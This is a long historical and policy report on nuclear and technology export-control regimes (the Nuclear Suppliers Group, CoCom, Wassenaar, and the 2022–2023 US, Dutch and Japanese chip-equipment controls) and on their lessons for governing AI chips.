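On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a civilian research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, called CIRUS, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Both had sold on weak terms that relied largely on India's promise of peaceful use. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", but American officials had told India in 1970 that nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Canada punished India by cutting off reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union supplied them instead.

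### Why suppliers formed a second group

A committee of nuclear suppliers already existed. The NPT's export rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process nuclear material, but the treaty does not list that equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met informally in Vienna to work out what the phrase covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Zangger Committee produced a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards.

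The list did not cover technology, such as designs and know-how. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, was not on the committee. Two months before the Indian test, American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the committee's rules if they feared that France would sell the same goods without safeguards. The National Security Archive includes their report in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

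Kissinger, then secretary of state, chose a small, private meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. West Germany would come only if France did, and Japan was unlikely to come otherwise. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, so Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and not interfere with signed contracts. When the French predicted that the outcome would be the "least common denominator", George Vest of the State Department replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

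The seven governments first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November. They could not agree on full-scope safeguards, a rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection, not just the plant or material it was buying. Canada, Britain and the United States favoured the rule. France thought it would impose the obligations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on countries that had rejected the treaty, as France had. Without full-scope safeguards, a country could buy one reactor under safeguards and build another that inspectors could not enter.

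The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. Stewart, in *Finally a functional regime* (2025), draws on British archives and attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal to meet. President Carter's officials also preferred to address their main worry, the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, through a separate international study.

### How the group works

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted the suppliers to start meeting again, and France's decision to join the NPT removed the main obstacle to requiring full-scope safeguards. The group made them a condition of supply in 1992. The Zangger Committee still exists, with a narrower task. At this year's NPT Review Conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explained how the two bodies divide their work.

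| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| First met | 1971 | 1975 |
| Members in 2026 | 39 | 48 |
| Basis | Article III of the NPT | Voluntary guidelines |
| Nuclear material and equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Technology, such as designs | No | Yes |
| Dual-use goods | No | Yes, since 1992 |

The suppliers' own trigger list covers reactors, heavy water, plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the technology for all of these. Before a government licenses a sale, the buyer's government must formally promise not to use the goods for explosives, to protect them physically, and to pass them on only under the same conditions. For the most sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment, the buyer's government also needs the supplier's consent before passing them to a third country.

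The dual-use list closes a gap that Iraq had exploited by buying unlisted industrial goods and using them to make items on the trigger list. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* counts 67 categories in the dual-use list that members agreed in Warsaw in 1992. Since no list can be complete, members added a "catch-all" rule in 2004, which lets a government stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a nuclear weapons programme. The lists also need regular revision, and one review that finished in 2013 produced 54 amendments.

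Suppose a company in a member state receives an order for high-frequency inverters, devices that control the speed of electric motors, including those in uranium centrifuges. The company applies to its own government for a licence. Officials check the inverters against the dual-use list and consider who wants them and why. If they refuse the licence, they notify the other members. The buyer may then try a company in a second member state. That country's government must consult the first before approving the sale, so it will know about the refusal, but it may still approve.

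No authority oversees the national licensing offices. The guidelines are not legally binding, and members never vote on individual licences. According to the group's own account, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records. If a member sells something it should not, the others can complain. They worried, for instance, when Russia agreed in 1994 to supply India with a power reactor and enriched uranium, two years after the group had made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply.

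### Pakistan and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, had access to centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He passed some to Pakistan in 1974 and went home the next year to run its enrichment programme. Pakistan could not make all the precision parts a centrifuge needs. A chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that it began buying components from Urenco's European suppliers in August 1975. A physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters.

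Britain suspected by 1976 that Pakistan was seeking inverters for enrichment, but inverters had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the trigger list. British trade officials disliked controlling them because it would harm other exports. Ministers went ahead with controls in late 1978, the same year that Pakistan had working centrifuges. Britain had to lobby other governments one by one, first five whose companies were known to make inverters, then six more whose companies might make them.

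Stewart thinks the suppliers could have coordinated such controls much sooner if they had kept meeting. That is plausible, but meetings alone might not have been enough. The group met in 1976 and 1977 without seriously tackling dual-use goods. Britain also avoided working through the group because it was wary of involving the Soviet Union and knew France preferred informal approaches.

Khan later used his buying network to sell as well. In 1987 Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. They struggled to buy parts and build centrifuges themselves, and in 1993 they returned to the network for machines and components. The network then set out to supply its next customer, Libya, with an entire enrichment plant.

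Libya's order was spread across several countries. The Malaysian company SCOPE agreed to make thousands of aluminium components of 14 kinds, up to about 15 per cent of all the parts ordered, while Turkish workshops made motors and frequency converters (Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*). The South African company Tradefin spent three years building a 200-ton processing system, then took it apart and packed it into shipping containers. A South African official valued the system at about $33 million (the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*).

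This division of labour helped the network hide, because no workshop had to make anything that looked like a centrifuge. SCOPE belonged to a petroleum services group and did general precision engineering. According to a report reproduced by Iran Watch, Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's components could not form a complete centrifuge on their own. The centrifuge designs were easy to copy, but unlike copied AI model weights, they were useless without factories to build the hardware.

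The same factories and shipments exposed the network. According to a newspaper account republished by OODA Loop, the CIA had infiltrated SCOPE, and satellites followed one consignment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003 the authorities removed five containers from the ship at the Italian port of Taranto. Libya soon gave up its weapons programme, and investigators traced much of the rest of the network.

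Intelligence agencies deserve most of the credit for this. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* notes that the cargo was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, and by then the network had been selling for about sixteen years. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the suppliers' group, but others in the network worked in South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey, which were members. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to maintain export controls, which closed the gap left by non-members, at least on paper. Robichaud, in Asterisk, thinks the barriers to proliferation held up surprisingly well even against Khan. Libya never completed its plant, but Iran built its enrichment programme at Natanz on what Khan sold it.

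### The exemption for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced a plan for civilian nuclear trade. India had never joined the NPT and had tested weapons again in 1998. It also kept its military plants closed to inspectors, so the full-scope rule barred the trade. The United States asked the other suppliers to waive the rule for India, whose earlier test had led them to form the group, and they agreed on 6 September 2008.

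The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) allows members to sell India items from both lists for use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. Members took note of the voluntary commitments India made in return. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept an Additional Protocol for the civilian side, follow the group's export rules, refrain from spreading enrichment technology to states without it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The waiver does not automatically stop trade if India tests again, but a member that objects can call for consultations.

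The American government wanted the deal for strategic reasons. Its official text, reproduced in Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, described India as a "key strategic partner" and argued that the waiver had brought India into the non-proliferation regime. Suppliers also had a commercial interest in a country of more than a billion people that wanted to build many more reactors, and the waiver refers to India's energy needs. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and said the group had agreed to it reluctantly.

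Supporters could point out that inspectors gained access to more Indian facilities and that India, a potential supplier, adopted the group's rules. But India kept its weapons and the plants that made material for them, and imported fuel for civilian reactors could free its own uranium for military use. States that had renounced the bomb and opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors saw India get much of the same trade without doing either. Because the group decides by consensus, any member could have blocked the waiver, but it would have had to defy the United States and disappoint the suppliers that hoped to sell reactors.

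India and Pakistan have since applied to join the group. Members have turned both down because they are not parties to the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. India can therefore buy nuclear goods under the group's rules but has no vote on them.

### Does a supplier group need a monopoly?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" and argues that such cartels work only when members control something nobody else can get without them. It names plutonium and enriched uranium as the materials controlled in the nuclear case and argues that AI has no equivalent.

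The events of the 1970s largely support the general claim. Canada could not punish India while the Soviet Union was willing to sell, and Britain could not keep inverters from Pakistan while companies in perhaps eleven other countries could make them. But the article is wrong about where the monopoly lay. Plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured, and Pakistan enriched its own uranium once it had the machines. The suppliers' leverage came from equipment and expertise, which many countries could provide. They built something close to a monopoly by recruiting the other sellers, growing from seven members to 48, but each new member gained a veto.

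Export controls can also be useful without being complete. As early as January 1976, Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology by itself. Iran had centrifuge designs in 1987 but returned six years later to seek machines and parts. Some of that delay probably came from poor engineering rather than export controls, but when a buyer cannot easily turn designs into hardware, there is more time for other measures.

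The Indian waiver suggests that a cartel needs members who value the rule more than the sale, as well as control of the goods. The article leaves out the first condition. By 2008 the suppliers together controlled most of the reactors and fuel that India wanted to import, but they chose to sell.

### The complaint of the excluded

States outside the group have long objected that countries with advanced nuclear industries wrote the rules for everyone else. The founders expected this objection, and French officials warned in 1978 that another meeting would revive the feeling among outsiders that the suppliers were ganging up on them. The members had discussed admitting developing countries that bought nuclear technology, possibly including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. They also considered inviting Australia, a potential uranium exporter, but did not because they would then have had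 to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

The nuclear-armed members also protected their own interests. The 1970s guidelines applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons, and one of Britain's stated aims in the talks was to protect its status as a nuclear power. When members drew up the dual-use list, Britain's defence ministry worried that the new controls might make it harder to buy goods for British weapons.

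In the IAEA circular, the suppliers reply that they are carrying out their treaty duty not to help others build weapons, and that predictable rules make peaceful trade easier. They say they have refused few NPT members, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most of the group's members import much of their nuclear technology and must give the same assurances as outsiders. The guidelines are public, any state may adopt them, and new suppliers may apply to join. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered at the 2026 Review Conference, adds that the group supports the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology.

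The reply answers the charge that the group exists to keep poor countries from using nuclear power, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about who makes the rules. A state that adopts the guidelines without joining the group gains no rights by doing so. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim about refusals, because members share notices of refusals only among themselves. The suppliers describe their standard as non-discriminatory, which is hard to reconcile with a waiver for one named country.

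Still, the suppliers can point to the NPT's bargain, which nearly every buyer has accepted. Kamel argues that an exclusive AI club modelled on the group would need a similar bargain with the rest of the world, including a plan for sharing the technology's benefits.

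## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to keep from communist countries. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group will, in principle, sell to any state that accepts their conditions, but CoCom gave the Soviet Union no such option. CoCom started work in Paris with seven members, had fifteen by 1953 and ended with seventeen: Japan, Australia and every NATO member except Iceland.

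### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members signed no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that they had ever put their understanding in writing. No government had a legal duty to attend or obey. The informality suited countries whose voters or laws might not have tolerated an open embargo. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, France above all, would not acknowledge it in public. CoCom also had a staff of only about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, according to Wrubel (1989) in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*.

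The committee kept three secret lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most arguments concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods (usable for both civilian and military purposes) such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these without the others' permission. They could sell a second class only in fixed quantities, and had to monitor how buyers used a third. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958. Although the lists were secret, a careful reader could work out most of their contents, because the United States published its own control list and marked the items its allies also controlled.

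Suppose a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland in the 1970s. It applied to the French government, which took the request to the committee's weekly meeting. The other governments had 18 days to answer, though the United States, where several departments reviewed each case, was often late. If any government objected, the request was refused. If France thought the sale vital, it could declare a national interest and go ahead anyway, though members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. It could also let the sale go ahead without telling the committee.

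Wrubel recounts a case in which France sold metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviets ten such presses. American officials refused, then changed their minds when they learned that the Soviets could get such presses from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. The French would not admit to their own sale, so the committee turned the American company down.

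Outright refusals were rare. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, but it also made the most requests, 419 that year, because its companies led the world in computers.

American aid kept the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. No president carried out the threat. American officials agreed to allies' requests for exceptions, which gave the president grounds for continuing the aid. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid, and the threat had lost much of its force.

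The United States also had influence through its control of American technology. A French company that had bought controlled American goods needed an American licence to resell them, even from France. No other member claimed such a power. Allies resented it, and some suspected American officials of helping American companies by delaying allies' requests. "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter," one French spokesman said.

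According to a study by the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Soviet buyers could still look for a company willing to lie.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

In the mid-1970s Soviet officials asked the Toshiba Machine Company, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by the Toshiba Corporation, for advanced milling machines. Toshiba Machine refused, and a French company apparently filled the order. When the Soviets hinted at another purchase in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told its export manager to win the order by whatever means it took. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports these details from an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned from a New York law firm.

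The Soviet navy learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American submariner, that the United States could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. It needed quieter propellers. Smoother blades make less noise, but cutting them requires a machine that can move in several directions at once. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement, so the ban covered Toshiba Machine's MBP-110, which had nine.

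A Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB approached Toshiba Machine through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company. In 1981 the parties agreed on the sale of four machines for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing propellers.

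Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler equipment. No Japanese official noticed that the exported machines did not match the permit. When Soviet visitors came to the factory, engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and showed them the rest once the plant was empty. By December 1983, two of the machines were in a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine then sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, disguising them as drilling equipment.

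Accounts differ on how the allies found out. Japanese officials said that the head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sales unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had deduced the sales from a series of clues. MITI's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story while employees burned records in the factory furnaces. The press reported the allegations in the spring of 1987. On 30 April Japanese police raided 14 of the company's offices and employees' homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence, according to the chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

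Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. The criminal penalties were light. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences (the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*). Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, but the authorities had charged only one person when the two-year time limit for prosecuting export offences ran out in June 1987. Norwegian police also found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

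Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate backed an amendment by Senator Jake Garn to ban both parent companies and all their affiliates from the American market for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the amendment, arguing that mandatory punishment would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate. Large American companies, including IBM and AT&T, also lobbied against it.

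The final penalties were much narrower. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred the American government from buying from the two parents or the two subsidiaries for three years from 28 December 1988, with some exceptions. The ban on imports covered only the subsidiaries, so the Toshiba Corporation kept its American customers. Time had estimated that a full ban could cost it $2.8 billion a year. The same trade law set a penalty of two to five years for any foreign company whose breach of CoCom-based rules substantially improved certain Soviet bloc military capabilities. That provision, *Multilateral export control violations*, is still in the US Code, although CoCom and the Soviet bloc no longer exist.

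Nobody established how much the machines had helped the Soviet navy. One Pentagon official put the cost of regaining the lost advantage at $25 billion to $30 billion, while King's College London cites claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet Union was also making its submarines quieter on its own, and Toshiba maintained that the Soviets already had similar French equipment (the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). But even the lowest figure is more than thirty times the price of the eight machines. A company that breaks the rules earns a small part of what the breach may cost everyone else, so it has little reason of its own to be careful.

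The scandal did more to tighten enforcement than years of quiet American complaints. Japan raised the maximum prison term for export offences from three years to five, lengthened the trade bans it could impose and doubled its number of investigators. Norway proposed extending its time limit for prosecutions to ten years. Early in 1988 CoCom's members agreed on stricter enforcement and a shorter list of controlled goods. They kept controls on computers more powerful than a mid-range personal computer, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

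### Chasing the speed of computers

Computers had long been the hardest products for CoCom to control. They made up at least half the value of the exceptions it approved every year from 1973 to 1977. CoCom's computer controls are also the closest precedent for controls on AI chips, because officials had to limit the performance of a product that kept getting faster.

In the 1990s the United States measured computers by raw speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which is only a rough guide to how well a machine does a particular job. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies, in the first tier, could buy any computer without a licence, while countries in the fourth, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The disputes were over the third tier, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

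The limits for that tier appear in two reports by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), and in a notice by the Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
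| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit also rose in 1999 and early 2000. GAO counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. From 1996 to 2002 the civilian limit doubled every fifteen months on average. The first of these changes alone removed most of the licensing work. GAO's earlier report *Export Controls* records that the government issued 395 licences for computer exports in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

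The rules applied to single machines, so buyers could get around them by linking many small computers into a cluster. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the president set for single machines the following year. An Indian computer centre that the American government had blacklisted as a weapons risk was advertising its own clustered design. In 2000 GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. However, clusters were harder to run than to build, because without commercial software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

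Two years later GAO judged the increase to 190,000 MTOPS premature. The White House had justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers of about that speed by early 2002. When the auditors contacted the companies, they found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had made no formal study of its own.

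Defence officials told the auditors that they had based the limit on the market and what they thought they could control, rather than on what a buyer could do with the machine. A 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had found that a computer with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. The new limit was about 19 times as high. American officials also could not easily check what happened to the computers they did license. More than 700 inspections of buyers in China were outstanding, because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

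No enforceable limit was low enough to keep useful computers from weapons designers. Although the two reports seem to conflict, this explains both why the first called the controls ineffective and why the second objected to loosening them.

American rules for AI chips also use performance limits, so buyers again have a reason to link many chips that fall below the limit. But very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a cluster builder in 1999 could use ordinary processors sold all over the world.

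The last increase also showed that the United States led its allies in setting the limits. It raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS without its partners' agreement, while theirs stayed at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. State Department officials warned that the move might make it harder to agree on other controls. The partners adopted the American figure that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

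### What replaced CoCom

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

Wassenaar's members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods that deserve special scrutiny, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and no other member can veto it. In CoCom, by contrast, France could block a West German company's request to sell a listed machine to Moscow.

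Any Wassenaar member can veto changes to the control lists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* that members usually have only one chance a year to add an item, and that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Members also ruled out a CoCom-style embargo in the founding document, where they agreed that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

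Western governments set up CoCom to keep technology from the Soviet Union. They now need Russia's consent to add an item such as a chipmaking machine to the control lists of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since 2022 Russia has vetoed updates and kept emerging technologies off the lists, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*.

Members may control more than the lists require without that consent. Like-minded governments have begun to agree on extra items and write them into national law, an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". The Netherlands and Japan introduced their 2023 rules on chipmaking equipment this way, and Japan used the 1949 trade law it had tightened after the Toshiba affair.

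Allies' export control laws do not always reach as far as American ones. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. European Union countries have no export blacklist for particular companies and must use sanctions law instead. CSIS nevertheless finds that most allies already have the legal power to restrict additional chips and machines. Where they have not done so, it is partly because they have too little capacity to enforce the rules and too little will to adopt them.

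### The case for a CoCom 2.0

Just Security proposes a smaller body that would cover only chip technology. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would start with common controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. They could update their rules without Russia's agreement. If they all imposed controls on the same day, China would have less time to stockpile machines between one country's announcement and another's law. American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would also give up the same sales, which would address the old complaint that companies in the strictest country lose business to foreign competitors.

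A bill in the US Congress, the Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act, would take a first step by requiring the State Department to work with allies on matching controls across the chip supply chain. The controls would cover materials such as photoresists and specialty gases as well as machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in late April 2026. Both chambers must still pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

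The STRIDE Act could require American diplomats to seek cooperation but could not compel allies to agree, so the committee also advanced a tougher bill, the MATCH Act. It would give allies 240 days to align with American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, after which the Commerce Department would apply American rules directly to the allies' equipment exports. Just Security compares this pressure to the Battle Act and also suggests using access to the American market as a reward, as in a trade agreement that obliges Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

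The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty, and it fears Chinese retaliation. In April 2026 China issued regulations that allow it to forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign laws it considers improper. ASML might then be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. Just Security argues that matching national controls would solve this problem, because the United States would no longer need to apply its own law abroad and China would lose its legal pretext.

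That would remove one pretext, but China also objects to Dutch policy itself. CSIS notes that the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands responded to growing Dutch alignment with Washington by warning that "China won't just swallow this". A Dutch law that matched the American one would still give China a reason to retaliate.

The economics have changed as well. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that Cold War controls worked as well as they did partly because the blocs traded little with each other. In the early 1980s, by Wrubel's figures, East–West trade made up 1.7 per cent of American exports and between 2 and 6 per cent of the trade of the larger West European countries. China is a far more important customer for the companies that would lose sales. The United States also no longer pays for its allies' reconstruction, so it would have to rely on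 tariffs and market access to secure their cooperation, and these also affect American companies that buy from those allies. Such companies helped weaken the sanctions on Toshiba.

Just Security's proposal also does not specify whether one member could veto another's sale. Without a veto, the new body would resemble Wassenaar without Russia, and each government could still license whatever exports it chose. A veto would require the Netherlands to give Washington a permanent say over ASML's exports, which is close to what the Dutch cabinet already objects to in the MATCH Act.

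## The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making equipment

Since 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have each restricted sales of advanced chip-making machines to China under separate national laws, without a treaty or a secretariat. Just Security proposes formalising this loose coalition.

Withholding a machine denies the buyer years of chip production, and a buyer that gets one still depends on the seller after delivery. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, maintain them and replace parts, and that a factory could not run without this work.

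### Which country makes what

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with photoresist. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern through a plate called a mask, an etching machine removes the unwanted material, and inspection machines check for defects.

| Country | Main machines | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
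| United States | Deposition, etching, inspection and measurement | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
| Netherlands | Lithography, including all EUV machines | ASML |
| Japan | Older lithography, photoresist coating, etching, mask-making | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon |

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* identifies eleven types of advanced equipment for which American technology has no foreign substitute. It describes the Dutch and Japanese choke points as even stronger, because companies in those two countries made more than 99 per cent of the world's main lithography machines in 2019.

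Lithography matters so much because the wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the machine can print. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 has a limit of about 10.

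A chipmaker without EUV machines can still print finer patterns by splitting a layer across several DUV exposures. This technique, called multipatterning, is slower and more expensive, and each extra exposure adds a risk of misalignment. The allies have argued mostly about DUV machines because multipatterning lets chipmakers use them for some of the work EUV machines do.

### From one country's rules to three

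The Dutch government stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019. On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further, and did so alone. Its rules aimed to stop Chinese-owned factories from making logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better, along with advanced memory. (The names of chip generations no longer correspond to any measured feature.)

American officials would by default refuse to allow sales of the eleven specialised types of equipment to Chinese-owned companies. Sales of machines that can make both old and new chips depended on which chips the factory made. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could buy no American machines for its 14-nanometre plants, but could still buy anything outside the eleven types for its 28-nanometre plants. The rules also covered components and technical advice. Foreign-owned factories in China were treated more leniently,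 and Taiwanese and South Korean companies soon received one-year authorisations to keep equipping theirs.

CSIS calls the United States' decision to act before its allies a gamble. China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had become less interested in competing in the types of equipment that American companies dominate, because new products could cost billions of dollars to develop and might win only a small share of the market. A Chinese market without American competitors could have made the investment worthwhile, and the United States would then have lost revenue and created stronger rivals while hardly slowing China. But waiting would have given Chinese companies, which were buying machines as fast as they could, time to buy more. By moving first, American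 officials could also show that they were willing to bear the burden they were asking allies to share.

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American controls. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because details remained open, and none of the three governments published a text. Sources told CSIS that it covered advanced lithography and included a promise not to replace the American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. The two allies had asked for secrecy, probably to discourage Chinese retaliation.

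| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation |
| Equipment | Eleven advanced types, plus any machine for an advanced factory | 23 types | Newer DUV immersion machines and some deposition equipment |
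| Names China | Yes | No | No |
| Bars servicing in advanced Chinese factories | Yes | No | No |

Article 9 allows an EU member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, to control goods that are not on any common list. The Dutch and Japanese rules require a licence to export certain types of machine, and officials decide case by case who may receive them. The American rules cover an entire country, and the restrictions on a buyer depend on what its factory makes.

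### What China bought in the gaps

The Dutch rules came almost a year after the American ones, and ASML held licences to deliver some restricted machines to China until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. ASML's annual sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to about €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Stockpiling does not explain all of the increase, because ASML was also filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere postponed theirs.

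The Dutch rules of 2023 also left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can make 7-nanometre-class chips with multipatterning. The United States claimed authority over sales of these models to advanced Chinese factories in October 2023, and the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for them in September 2024.

Another gap arose because the rules depended on the factory a machine was ordered for, and a machine ordered for a 28-nanometre plant may work just as well in a more advanced one. Although China had lost access to the best machines, a committee of the US House of Representatives found in October 2025 that the five largest toolmakers had sold it $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Most of those sales were legal.

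### The foreign direct product rule

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the country or contain enough of its parts. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how the goods were made. Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a Chinese factory an etching machine built in Japan. The rule can apply if the machine is a direct product of American software or technology, or comes from a plant whose main equipment is. If the rule also covers the buyer, the destination or the intended use, the company needs an American licence, even though the machine has never been in the United States. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of the American technology it depends on.

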